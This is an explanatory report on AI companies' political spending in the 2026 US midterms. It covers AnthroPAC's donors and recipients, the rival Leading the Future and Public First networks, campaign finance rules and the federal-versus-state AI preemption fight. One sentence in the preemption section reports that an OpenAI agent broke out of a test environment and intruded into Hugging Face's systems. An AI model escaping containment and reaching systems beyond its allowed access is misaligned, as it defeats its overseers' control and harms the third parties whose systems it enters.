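# AnthroPAC and AI industry political spending in the 2026 US midterms

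## How does AI money legally enter a US election, and how much was there?

The US midterm elections of November 3, 2026 decided who would sit in Congress for the rest of President Donald Trump's term, and so who would write or block federal AI law. A central question was whether such a law would override the AI laws that states had begun to pass. Proposals to do so failed twice in Congress in 2025 (NOTUS, 2026). AI companies, their executives and their investors wanted to influence the outcome early because, as the political scientist David Primo told ABC News in *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026), "once a regulatory system gets entrenched, it's really hard to change it."

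Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, registered an employee-funded political action committee called AnthroPAC on April 3, 2026. Far larger sums moved through two rival networks described in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president and investors, wants light regulation. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants tighter rules. Meta, the owner of Facebook, built its own committees. Democrats won control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that the pro-AI committees had struggled to turn their money into victories.

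### Three legal vehicles

Federal law bars a company from giving its own money, known as treasury money, to a candidate for Congress. A company that wants to help candidates directly therefore sets up a connected PAC, a committee that collects voluntary gifts from the company's staff and passes them on. The legal term is "separate segregated fund", because the committee's money has to stay apart from the company's. The company may pay the committee's running costs, but all the money given to candidates has to come from individuals. AnthroPAC is a connected PAC, and when it was founded, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that it would give to candidates of both parties.

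Federal law keeps these sums small. *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025), published by the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers campaign finance law, lists the current limits. One person may give a PAC $5,000 a year. The PAC may then give a candidate $5,000 per election if it has "multicandidate" status, or $3,500 if it does not. To earn that status, a PAC must have been registered for six months, have more than 50 donors, and have given to at least five federal candidates, so AnthroPAC could not have qualified for the higher limit before October. Primary and general elections count separately, as the legal blog Inside Political Law (2025) explains, so a candidate who runs in both can take a total of $10,000 from a PAC with multicandidate status and $7,000 from one without it.

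However, a new committee may give a national party committee $44,300 a year, while a multicandidate PAC may give only $15,000. Both kinds of PAC must file public reports with the FEC that list the candidates they fund and the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in a year.

A super PAC, by contrast, may take unlimited sums, including from corporations and labor unions, and spend unlimited sums urging people to vote for or against a candidate. It may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with their campaigns. This uncoordinated spending is legally called an independent expenditure. Super PACs must name their donors in regular reports and file notices of larger independent expenditures within 24 or 48 hours. According to the FEC's *Browse data* page, these notices list who was paid, the purpose, date and amount of the payment, and the candidate supported or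 opposed. The larger expenditures therefore become public almost at once, but the donors behind them may not be named for months.

A 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the tax code, is an advocacy group that may lobby, advertise and do some election work, provided that elections are not its main purpose. Anyone, including a company, may give it any amount, and it usually does not have to disclose its donors. It may run an "issue ad" that names a candidate and praises or condemns the candidate's record on AI. NOTUS notes that if the ad avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group need only file a yearly return with the tax authorities that gives its total income. However, the FEC keeps a separate register of "electioneering communications", which covers broadcast ads that name a candidate shortly before an election. Carefully worded mailers and online ads can stay out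 of the federal election record altogether.

Both large AI networks combine a nonprofit with super PACs. Leading the Future has a super PAC for Democrats (Think Big), one for Republicans (American Mission), and a nonprofit arm, Build American AI. The opposing network, Public First, also has one super PAC for each party (Jobs and Democracy, Defending Our Values) and a nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026. In April, Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, and federal election law did not require the group to name its donors.

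### Following $5,000 and $5 million

Suppose an engineer at an AI company has $5,000 to give, and the company itself has $5 million.

If the engineer gives the $5,000 to the company's connected PAC, that is the most they can give that committee in a year. A new committee could give $3,500 of it to one candidate for the primary and keep the other $1,500 for the same candidate's general election, or for someone else. With multicandidate status, it could give the full $5,000 at once. The candidate's campaign decides whether to spend the money on rent, salaries or advertising, which is why campaigns value such gifts more than their size suggests. If the engineer gives to a super PAC instead, the money can pay for ads that the candidate has no say in. The engineer's name appears in the federal record in both cases. If the engineer gives to a nonprofit, the money might pay for part of a poll or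 a lobbyist's time, and the public would normally never learn where it came from.

The company cannot contribute its $5 million to the connected PAC. To raise that much in a year, the PAC would need 1,000 employees to each give the $5,000 maximum. Giving it all to candidates would also be hard, because at $10,000 per candidate the PAC would have to fund 500 candidates to the limit in a year when roughly 470 House and Senate seats were up for election.

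A super PAC could accept the whole $5 million in one transfer and spend it on a single House primary. It would name the company in its next report. A nonprofit could also take the full amount, spend some of it on issue ads and lobbying, and give the rest to a linked super PAC. That super PAC would report the nonprofit as its donor, so its filing would not identify the company. Donors can also attach conditions to their money. According to Sledge, Anthropic stipulated that its donation to Public First's nonprofit not be spent on elections. Such a condition covers only that donor's money, so the nonprofit can still spend other donors' money on campaigns.

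A connected PAC can openly give each candidate up to $10,000, which can help build a modest, direct relationship but do little else. A donor who wants to change the result of a race needs a super PAC, and also a nonprofit to stay anonymous.

### A regulator that could not act

Throughout the 2026 campaign year, the FEC, the agency responsible for these rules, lacked the power to enforce them. It has six seats and needs four members for a quorum, the minimum for any major decision. In an April 2026 court notice, the FEC (2026) stated that it had been without a quorum since May 1, 2025. The Congressional Research Service explains that without a quorum the commission cannot hold hearings, issue rules or enforce the law. The law stays in force, the commission can enforce it later, and the Justice Department can still bring criminal cases.

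Later enforcement must still meet a five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, though. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, about a third of them close to that limit. Only two commissioners remained, both Democrats. The Senate expected to vote on December 7, 2026 on two Republican nominees, who would bring the commission back to four members after 19 months and one complete midterm election without a quorum. A quorum would not fix the commission's frequent ties between the parties or its loss of experienced staff.

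CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026) noted that the gap came during what forecasters expected to be the most expensive election cycle on record. Staff kept publishing reports and querying gifts that looked too large, so the figures below for AI money rest on a working system of disclosure. But a committee that hid a donor or coordinated with a campaign faced no civil penalty before the vote, and a group unsure whether a new arrangement was legal could not get an official opinion. Michael Beckel of the watchdog group Issue One told Greenwood that the agency "couldn't call a single foul."

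### Why the published totals differ

During 2026, the press reported the AI industry's election money as $185 million, $79 million and $110 million, and as $250 million when combined with cryptocurrency's. Most of these figures are compatible because they measure the money at different stages between donation and television advertising.

The broadest measure is money pledged. The Nation (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action, which is backed by White House adviser David Sacks, pledged $100 million. Because the group is a 501(c)(4), FEC filings may never show how much of that pledge it fulfilled.

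Announced fundraising totals are hardly more reliable. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. The super PAC's FEC report showed $50.3 million, and its two partner super PACs had taken in another $750,000 from outside the network. That leaves about $74 million of the announced sum outside the filings. Some of it will have gone to nonprofits, and some may have been pledges that donors had not yet paid, but public records don't show how much falls into each category. The cash figures have a similar gap, since the network reported $70 million on hand at the end of 2025 but its three super PACs held just under $50 million of that. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) found the same gap in February. By April, the announced total had passed $140 million.

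Money raised, strictly speaking, means receipts in FEC filings, but adding up receipts across committees can count the same money twice. *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (Axios, 2026) reports that Leading the Future sent $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission in the second quarter of 2026. Adding the receipts of all three committees counts that $20 million twice. Public First's lead super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the same quarter and passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy, so adding those two committees' receipts would count nearly every dollar twice. The FEC's own summaries avoid this by subtracting contributions from other committees.

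Money disbursed is everything a committee pays out, including salaries, legal fees and those same transfers. It also includes money that leaves federal politics, such as the $3 million that Leading the Future gave in the first quarter to American Mission Florida, a committee for state races. Federal filings show that payment but not how American Mission Florida spent it.

Independent expenditures are the narrowest measure and the best documented, since each one has a date, an amount and a candidate. *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), a CNBC analysis republished by the office of Representative Ted Lieu, reports that by the end of June the two biggest AI committees had spent at least $44 million on 40 House and Senate candidates and, by their own account, had raised more than $200 million. Fortune (2026) gave a higher spending figure that same month,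 more than $50 million, because it counted all AI-related super PACs. The Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), an advocacy group's tally of 17 committees, showed $237 million raised and $54 million spent as of June 12. All three put spending at about a quarter or less of the money the groups said they had.

Trackers can report different totals for the same candidate. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) found $274,485 in FEC data for the Public First network's support of Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, while the research group OpenSecrets had $262,625. For Representative Jared Moskowitz of Florida, the two available counts of Think Big's spending were $259,574 and $310,000. Committees file a quick notice, then a fuller report, and sometimes a correction, so a total depends on how the tracker's software treats the overlap.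 In Transformer's database, an amended filing replaces the earlier one (*About This Tracker*). Differences of this size matter little to the overall total.

### Reconciling the four figures

The $185 million figure is the one most likely to mislead. Gadget Review's *AI Is Buying the 2026 Midterms* credits it to The Washington Post and describes it as money that major AI players had steered into midterm campaigns. The figure makes sense as money pledged or raised. Leading the Future's $140 million and Anthropic's $20 million make $160 million, and Axios's February guide gives another $65 million for Meta. It cannot be money spent on federal races by April. Around April 10, the tracker run by Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, showed $11.71 million in independent expenditures by AI super PACs, of which $8.15 million came from the side favoring light regulation.

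The $79 million covers independent spending by AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats, as Sataua reported the day after the election. The count comes from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that the writer Molly White runs through the newsletter Citation Needed. Citation Needed's *Elections* page adds up the independent expenditures that super PACs on its list reported to the FEC, and shows direct gifts to candidates separately. The list includes groups outside the two big networks. White's election-night tally, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), includes the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, which spent just over $1 million in Michigan's Senate race alone, and the Guardrails Alliance, which spent $612,000 against one House candidate in North Carolina.

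*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million as the combined spending of crypto and AI super PACs. Crypto accounts for $170 million of that, so a headline figure for "crypto and AI" is mostly crypto spending. The remaining $80 million or so for AI matches the $79 million after rounding, but this is not an independent check, because both numbers come from the same tracker. The two industries also share donors. According to Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* page, by July AI sources had given $23.8 million to Fairshake, the leading crypto super PAC, and $42 million in support of Trump, who was not on the ballot. The page includes both sums in its total of $207 million in federal gifts from AI sources, which a reader could also mistake for midterm spending.

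The remaining figure, $110 million, comes from a Bloomberg headline of November 7 that doesn't define what it includes. It is $31 million more than Tech Influence Watch's count of $79 million. State races, the committees' running costs or a longer list of groups could explain the difference. The $79 million is the better figure for federal races because anyone can check it candidate by candidate.

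This total is still a minimum for AI money in the elections as a whole. It excludes nonprofits' issue ads and spending on races for governor and state legislature. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that both sides were spending heavily on those state races by August. The total also excludes unspent money, and Leading the Future's network still held $34 million on October 26, eight days before the vote.

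The table compares the camps. Its figures for each network's independent spending come from Citation Needed's *Networks* page as of July, so they do not add up to the November total. The page also shows Public First's super PACs spending more than twice what they had raised, most likely because super PACs report spending to the FEC within days but donors months later.

| Camp | Raised, announced or on hand | Independent spending on federal races |
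|---|---|---|
| Light regulation: Leading the Future network | More than $140 million announced, nonprofits included (April, Axios); $75.8 million raised by three super PACs (July, Citation Needed) | $24.7 million (July, Citation Needed) |
| Stronger regulation: Public First network | More than $50 million on hand at the nonprofit, by its own account (April, Axios); $9.2 million raised by three super PACs (July, Citation Needed) | $20.8 million (July, Citation Needed) |
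| Meta's own committees | $65 million (February, Axios) | Aimed at state races, which federal totals omit |
| All AI super PACs on Tech Influence Watch's list | No comparable figure | $79 million across 68 seats (November 4, Sataua) |

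## What do the rival groups disagree about in AI policy?

Leading the Future and Public First both accept some regulation of advanced AI, and both are open to Congress passing a single national law. They disagree mainly about whether that law should override the AI laws that states have already passed (preemption), and how much protection it would have to offer in exchange. CNBC called this the biggest difference between them in an analysis republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

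### How preemption works

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also bar states from regulating a whole subject, even if Congress sets no rules of its own.

If a company loses control of one of its AI models and people are hurt, California requires it to report the incident within 15 days. New York will require a report within 72 hours from January 2027. If Congress barred states from regulating AI without setting its own rules, both deadlines would disappear and no AI law would require a report. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, calls this "preempting with nothing." Congress could instead set a ceiling, which is a federal rule that states cannot exceed. If the federal deadline were 30 days, for example, New York could not require a report within 72 hours. Congress could also set a floor, a minimum that every company would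 have to meet, and New York could keep its faster deadline.

States can also avoid duplicate paperwork on their own. Law firm DWT's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's regulator may recognize a federal reporting standard that is at least roughly as strict as the state's. A company can then satisfy the state rule by following the federal standard and sending New York copies of its reports. California's law has a similar provision.

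### What the states had passed

State legislators introduced well over a thousand AI bills in 2025, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026). Far fewer became law, and only a handful deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws. Illinois's governor signed its law on July 6, 2026. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes two more that California added in September. One has the state designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and the other creates a register of AI auditors.

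Other state laws address different issues. Colorado's AI Act covers discrimination by automated systems in hiring and other high-stakes decisions. An earlier California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post summaries of the data they used to train their models.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, mattered most in the campaign because one of its sponsors, Alex Bores, ran for Congress. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and offer their models in New York. Businesses that only use or build on other companies' models are exempt. Covered developers must publish a basic report with each new frontier model, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

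Developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for handling catastrophic risks. The act defines these as foreseeable risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways, such as weapons assistance, autonomous cyberattacks or loss of control. These developers must summarize their risk assessments, disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, and report every three months on risks from models they use internally. The act does not set a safety standard that models must meet before release. Each company writes its own plan, and the state can penalize it for breaking its reporting duties or misdescribing what it does.

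The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher. New York governors can negotiate "chapter amendments", changes that the legislature agrees to pass after the governor signs a bill, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025 under such an agreement. According to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), the original text determined which companies were covered by how much they spent on computing power. The amendments replaced that test with the $500 million revenue test, lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Hochul also won weaker reporting requirements. She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

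The changes brought the act close to California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53. New York still goes further by setting a shorter reporting deadline, letting its regulator write new rules, and requiring large developers to register with the state and help pay for the office that supervises them. Fines run from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones, and $3 million is at most 0.6% of a large developer's annual revenue.

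### From the failed moratorium to election day

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a large budget bill, with no federal safety duties to replace them. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Later that year Congress considered limiting state AI laws through the annual defense bill. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* opposed this attempt, which also failed.

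President Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration needed the courts. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) recounts the administration's first success, which came in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to stop the Colorado AI Act. Two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case, and the state's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement. The court blocked enforcement three days later, and state lawmakers advanced a narrower replacement. Because Colorado gave way so early, the case is weak evidence of how a state that defended its law would fare.

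The White House went back to Congress on March 20, 2026, with its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The framework begins with child protection, calls for preemption of state laws on AI development, and opposes "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI," as quoted in ANSI's *National Policy Framework for AI Highlights Industry-led Standards, Workforce Development* (2026).

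Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans could not pass preemption of state AI laws without Democrats and had to offer something in return. The White House tried to trade it for online-safety rules. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered federal duties for AI developers. They released a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on June 4. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them.

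The draft's federal duties are much like New York's. They apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and require a published safety plan. The draft also uses the same threshold for catastrophic risk, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Its penalty of up to $1 million a day could exceed New York's maximum fine in four days. State attorneys general would keep the power to enforce the standards. A document from Trahan's office describes the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as "federalized", but lists California's training-data law as preempted. On frontier safety, companies would have duties similar to their existing ones, but states could no longer add to them.

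On July 23, the same six sponsors introduced a separate FRONTIER Act. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill, drawn from the larger draft, with audits and transparency reports. Federal action had become more urgent by then because an OpenAI agent had broken out of a test environment that month and intruded into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about self-improving AI, which LaCasse reports largely prompted a new Senate effort by Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

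Their draft went well beyond transparency. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters account that the bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The senators could not agree on who would run the safety tests, among other issues. By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, quote Cruz as saying, "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill." On election day, the states' frontier laws still stood, with no federal replacement.

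### The case for one national standard

Leading the Future has opposed state-by-state regulation of AI. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) quotes an early ad from the group against a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". The case against state rules is stronger than the ad suggests. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so a state that regulates model development in effect regulates it for the whole country. Voters in Texas have no say over a rule that New York imposes on a model they use. If fifty states each set their own definitions, deadlines and audits, companies would spend time on compliance that their Chinese competitors would not. The federal government also has some of the relevant expertise, especially on biological and nuclear weapons. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, adds that Congress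 should settle the structure now, while it is "still the early innings of the technology."

The chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association also argued to S&P Global (2025) that preemption would cut government procurement costs and raise tax revenue through faster growth. That projection assumes that AI will produce a productivity boom and that state rules would hold it back, and the second assumption is the one in dispute.

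So far, the patchwork of state frontier safety laws consists of a few similar laws, and New York changed its bill specifically to match California's more closely. These laws exempt companies that do not train very large models, so the usual worry about small startups has little force here. It is also unclear whether state rules have slowed any company down. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a preview for about two weeks before their full release, at the request of the Trump administration rather than a state.

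But state laws may not stay similar. Anthropic has backed successively stronger bills in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts, and its head of state government relations told Politico that the company looks for legislation that "meaningfully raises the bar on safety." OpenAI prefers what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states align around a common baseline. If Anthropic's approach succeeds, state rules will diverge, at least for a time, and the argument that they form a patchwork will be stronger than it was in 2026.

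### The case for keeping state laws until Congress acts

Public First Action's opposition to federal preemption of state AI laws is conditional. When Anthropic announced its gift to the group, it said the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards." Brad Carson, who leads the group, told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order."

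The best argument for the condition is that state legislatures passed frontier safety laws while Congress passed none. If Congress overrode those laws first and promised safeguards later, AI companies would already have what they most wanted and would have less reason to support the safeguards. Federal institutions were also unsettled. The director of the federal center that evaluates frontier models left after three months, and in September more than two dozen AI safety advocates were still asking the White House to publish details of its voluntary safety framework.

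Carson objected even to the Obernolte–Trahan draft, which does contain federal duties. Carson, who is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a separate advocacy group, told Roll Call that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling" and stop states from responding to new harms. The three-year limit partly addresses this concern, since states would regain their powers if Congress did not renew the ban. The exemption for laws on use and deployment should also preserve much of states' consumer protection. Safety groups replied that the ban would reach further in practice. The boundary is hard to draw. A state rule barring chatbots from discussing self-harm with children regulates use, but a company may have to train its model differently to comply.

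Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, said, "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts." Yet two months later, in Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), a senior policy manager at the same organization warned against letting the preemption dispute derail federal legislation that the country needs. The main risk in Public First's position is that if no federal offer ever counts as adequate, there may be no federal testing requirement, and states cannot easily supply one that draws on classified knowledge of weapons.

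### Where they agree, issue by issue

The networks have similar positions on transparency. Leading the Future supports the RAISE Act as signed, so it accepts published safety plans and incident reports, at least in the form Hochul negotiated. Public First Action campaigns for AI safety, transparency and stronger oversight, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It would let states require more.

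The groups are less clearly divided on testing, partly because the donors' companies have changed their positions. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all "sufficiently capable" models. In September, OpenAI began lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and said it would support global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities." OpenAI's statements do not bind Leading the Future, which describes its goal more loosely as a "broad, national, consistent framework."

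The groups seem to differ more sharply on liability, though the evidence is indirect. Leading the Future came to support the RAISE Act only after Hochul had reduced its penalties and reporting duties, and it kept opposing Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. This suggests that it objects more to the penalties for breaking rules than to the rules themselves.

Both networks want to protect children online. Lieu noted that many Democrats recently backed a children's safety bill with minimum federal privacy standards that states could exceed. Agreement on child safety has not produced a deal on preemption, because House Majority Leader Steve Scalise says that overriding state laws will be "the foundation of anything we do."

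Public First Action supports export controls on advanced AI chips, according to the encyclopedia entry *Public First Action*. Leading the Future promised at its launch to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority" (Fortune, 2025), but did not mention chips in that pledge. The group's main funder, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed a letter in July 2026 urging the Trump administration to preserve access to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The signers argued that restrictions would hurt small businesses that rely on cheaper Chinese models. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei instead called for limits on China's access to chips. Both camps talk about beating China, Anthropic by denying it hardware and Leading the Future mostly by freeing American companies from state rules.

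Many voters worry about the cost and environmental effects of data centers, but data centers do not appear in Leading the Future's mission statement or in Axios's list of Public First Action's aims. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would probably not affect local decisions about where to build them, because it overrides only laws that specifically regulate model development.

### Do the labels fit?

"Light regulation" and "stronger regulation" describe the two networks more accurately than "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety," provided that the terms refer to a difference of degree. "Pro-innovation" fits Leading the Future's stated motive better than its demands, since it wants a national regulatory framework and supports New York's RAISE Act, which imposes new duties on the largest AI developers. "Pro-safety" has a similar problem, because Public First's most distinctive demand is about which government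 may regulate, and the RAISE Act, which it also supports, mostly requires companies to disclose their own safety plans and follow them. A legislator who is content with the RAISE Act as Hochul signed it agrees with both networks, but one who wants New York to restore the tougher version, and to remain free to do so, agrees only with Public First.

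## What is AnthroPAC, and whom did it fund?

By mid-October 2026, AnthroPAC had given $198,250 to 81 candidates, nearly all of them already in Congress, and had split the money almost evenly between the parties. It gave to both sides of the dispute over preempting state AI laws. Jay Obernolte, who drafted a bill to override some of those laws, received $3,500, as did Ted Lieu, a critic of preemption without federal rules.

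### Who set it up and who controls it

Anthropic registered AnthroPAC with the FEC on April 3, 2026, under committee number C00946111. Anthropic PBC is its "connected organization," the legal term for the company behind such a committee. Allison Rossi signed the registration as treasurer, and a bipartisan board oversees the committee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic files to create PAC aiming to back candidates from both parties*.

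A committee called "AnthropPAC", with an extra p, registered days after AnthroPAC, so the committee number is useful for telling their records apart. The *FEC Form 1* (2026) for AnthropPAC lists the number C00946376 and is signed by a different treasurer.

Anthropic was suing the Pentagon when it founded AnthroPAC. The Pentagon had scrapped a $200 million contract after the company asked for a say in how the military used Claude, and on February 27 it labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued on March 9, and a judge in San Francisco blocked the Pentagon's punitive measures about a week before the PAC registered.

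Employees can give AnthroPAC up to $5,000 a year, as Bloomberg Government correctly reported. In early coverage, the Washington Examiner wrote instead that employees could donate up to $5,000 per candidate for the 2026 cycle, confusing this limit with the one on the PAC's own gifts to candidates. The two are easy to confuse because an established PAC can also give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. That figure for PACs in general comes from *American Israel Public Affairs Committee*, a page on contributions.fyi, which compiles FEC data.

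An employee who gives $5,000 to AnthroPAC doesn't choose which candidates receive it. The PAC spreads the money across all its contributions, probably including some to candidates the employee would vote against.

### Where the money came from

AnthroPAC had raised $403,937 and spent $321,669 by October 14, leaving $82,268, according to Transformer's election tracker page *AnthroPAC* (2026) as it stood on December 1. These totals are a minimum because they exclude any gifts in the last three weeks of the campaign. Those would appear in the next FEC report, which covers October 15 to November 23 and was not due until December 3.

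AnthroPAC gave $198,250 to candidates and $123,500 to party groups and other political committees. These contributions add up to $321,750, which is $81 more than the total spending it reported. A small refund or correction could explain the difference. The contributions leave nothing for salaries, lawyers or advertising, so Anthropic presumably pays the running costs, as the law allows.

Transformer's *Anthropic*, a companion page on the company and its staff, lists 51 employees who gave AnthroPAC the full $5,000. Together they gave $255,000, or 63% of what the committee raised. Thirty-nine of them hold the title "member of technical staff", which Anthropic uses for its engineers and researchers. The rest include the co-founders Jack Clark and Sam McCandlish, two members of the policy team, and a few people in sales, recruiting and operations.

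Another 24 employees, including co-founder Jared Kaplan, had each given $2,080 in five installments of $416. Twelve such installments total $4,992, so these employees seem to have signed up to give almost the maximum over a full year. If they all continue, they will give about $120,000 a year, and AnthroPAC will enter the 2028 election cycle with a regular income it lacked in 2026.

### Who received it

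Transformer's list has 43 Republicans, who received $104,000, and 38 Democrats, who received $94,250. Republicans got 52% of the money and made up 53% of the recipients, close to their share of Congress (about 51% of current members, by contributions.fyi's count). Democrats received slightly more on average ($2,480 against $2,419) because more of them received $3,500.

At least 80 of the 81 recipients were sitting members of Congress. The possible exception is Mike Rogers, because Transformer's table doesn't list his state and two Republicans of that name were active in 2026. One is the Alabama congressman who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, and the other is a former Michigan congressman who ran for the Senate. The Alabama congressman is the more likely recipient, because AnthroPAC gave to the leaders of several similar committees.

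On five committees, AnthroPAC appears to have funded both the Republican chair and the most senior Democrat.

| Committee | Republican chair | Senior Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| House Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie, $3,500 | Frank Pallone, $2,500 |
| House Armed Services | Mike Rogers, $2,500 (probably) | Adam Smith, $2,000 |
| House Foreign Affairs | Brian Mast, $2,500 | Gregory Meeks, $2,500 |
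| House Intelligence | Rick Crawford, $1,000 | Jim Himes, $2,000 |
| Senate Intelligence | Tom Cotton, $2,500 | Mark Warner, $2,500 |

Energy and Commerce would handle most AI legislation in the House, and about a dozen of its members are on the list. The other four committees deal with defense, intelligence and foreign policy. These areas fit Anthropic's lobbying. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reported that the company spent nearly $2 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, with export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among its main subjects. Cotton and Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican who received $3,500, introduced the Senate and House versions of the Chip Security Act in 2025, which would require sellers of advanced AI chips to check where exported chips end up. The Pentagon dispute gave Anthropic another reason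 to want good relations with lawmakers who oversee the military, though the filings don't link any donation to the dispute.

Funding both leaders of a committee also protects a donor whichever party wins the election. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so they will take over the committee chairs, which normally go to the members who were the senior Democrats. AnthroPAC had already given to those members when they were in the minority.

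AnthroPAC also gave $3,500 each to Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader; Katherine Clark, the second-ranking House Democrat; and Tom Emmer, the Republican whip. But Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, who led the House Democrats, are not on the list of recipients. The list also omits Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, the three senators behind the AI safety talks that stalled in September, and Lori Trahan, the leading Democrat on Obernolte's draft. These gaps would be surprising if AnthroPAC were simply buying goodwill from the powerful, but some politicians refuse corporate PAC money, and AnthroPAC may not have reached others in its first six months.

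Of the 29 senators AnthroPAC funded, 18 were not up for election until 2028 or 2030. They received $55,000, more than a quarter of all the money it gave to candidates. This is the strongest evidence that AnthroPAC was not trying to decide the midterms, since a donor who cared mainly about who won in November would have given that money to candidates on the ballot.

### The party committees

AnthroPAC gave $15,000 to each of the four committees that the parties run to win seats in Congress. The National Republican Congressional Committee (NRCC), which works to elect House Republicans, received its money on June 29, the two Senate committees on August 6, and the House Democrats' committee on September 25.

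These gifts were probably meant to secure good relations with both party organizations, whose events bring donors and members of Congress together. They would do little to help either side, because the two committees in each pair exist largely to defeat each other's candidates, so equal gifts roughly cancel out.

The remaining $63,500 went to smaller committees. Six received $5,000 each, and five of them support Democrats: the campaign arms of the Black, Hispanic and Asian American groups in Congress, a fund for Democratic women, and one for the centrist New Democrats. The sixth was the House Conservatives Fund. Most of the others appear to be leadership PACs, which politicians set up to build influence within their party by raising money for colleagues.

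The names of some leadership PACs don't make their party clear, but this makes little difference to the overall balance. Democrats received 46% of the money AnthroPAC gave away if all the unclear PACs are Republican, and 56% if they are all Democratic.

### Why so many gifts were exactly $3,500

Twenty-five candidates received exactly $3,500, which was AnthroPAC's legal limit per candidate per election until at least October 3. AnthroPAC most likely meant to give its favored candidates as much as the law allowed.

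The details mostly support this. Emmer, Huizenga and Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, each received two contributions that add up to exactly the $3,500 limit. A committee that picked round numbers at random would be unlikely to do that three times. As contributions.fyi notes, totals for established PACs also cluster, but around multiples of $5,000, because that is their limit.

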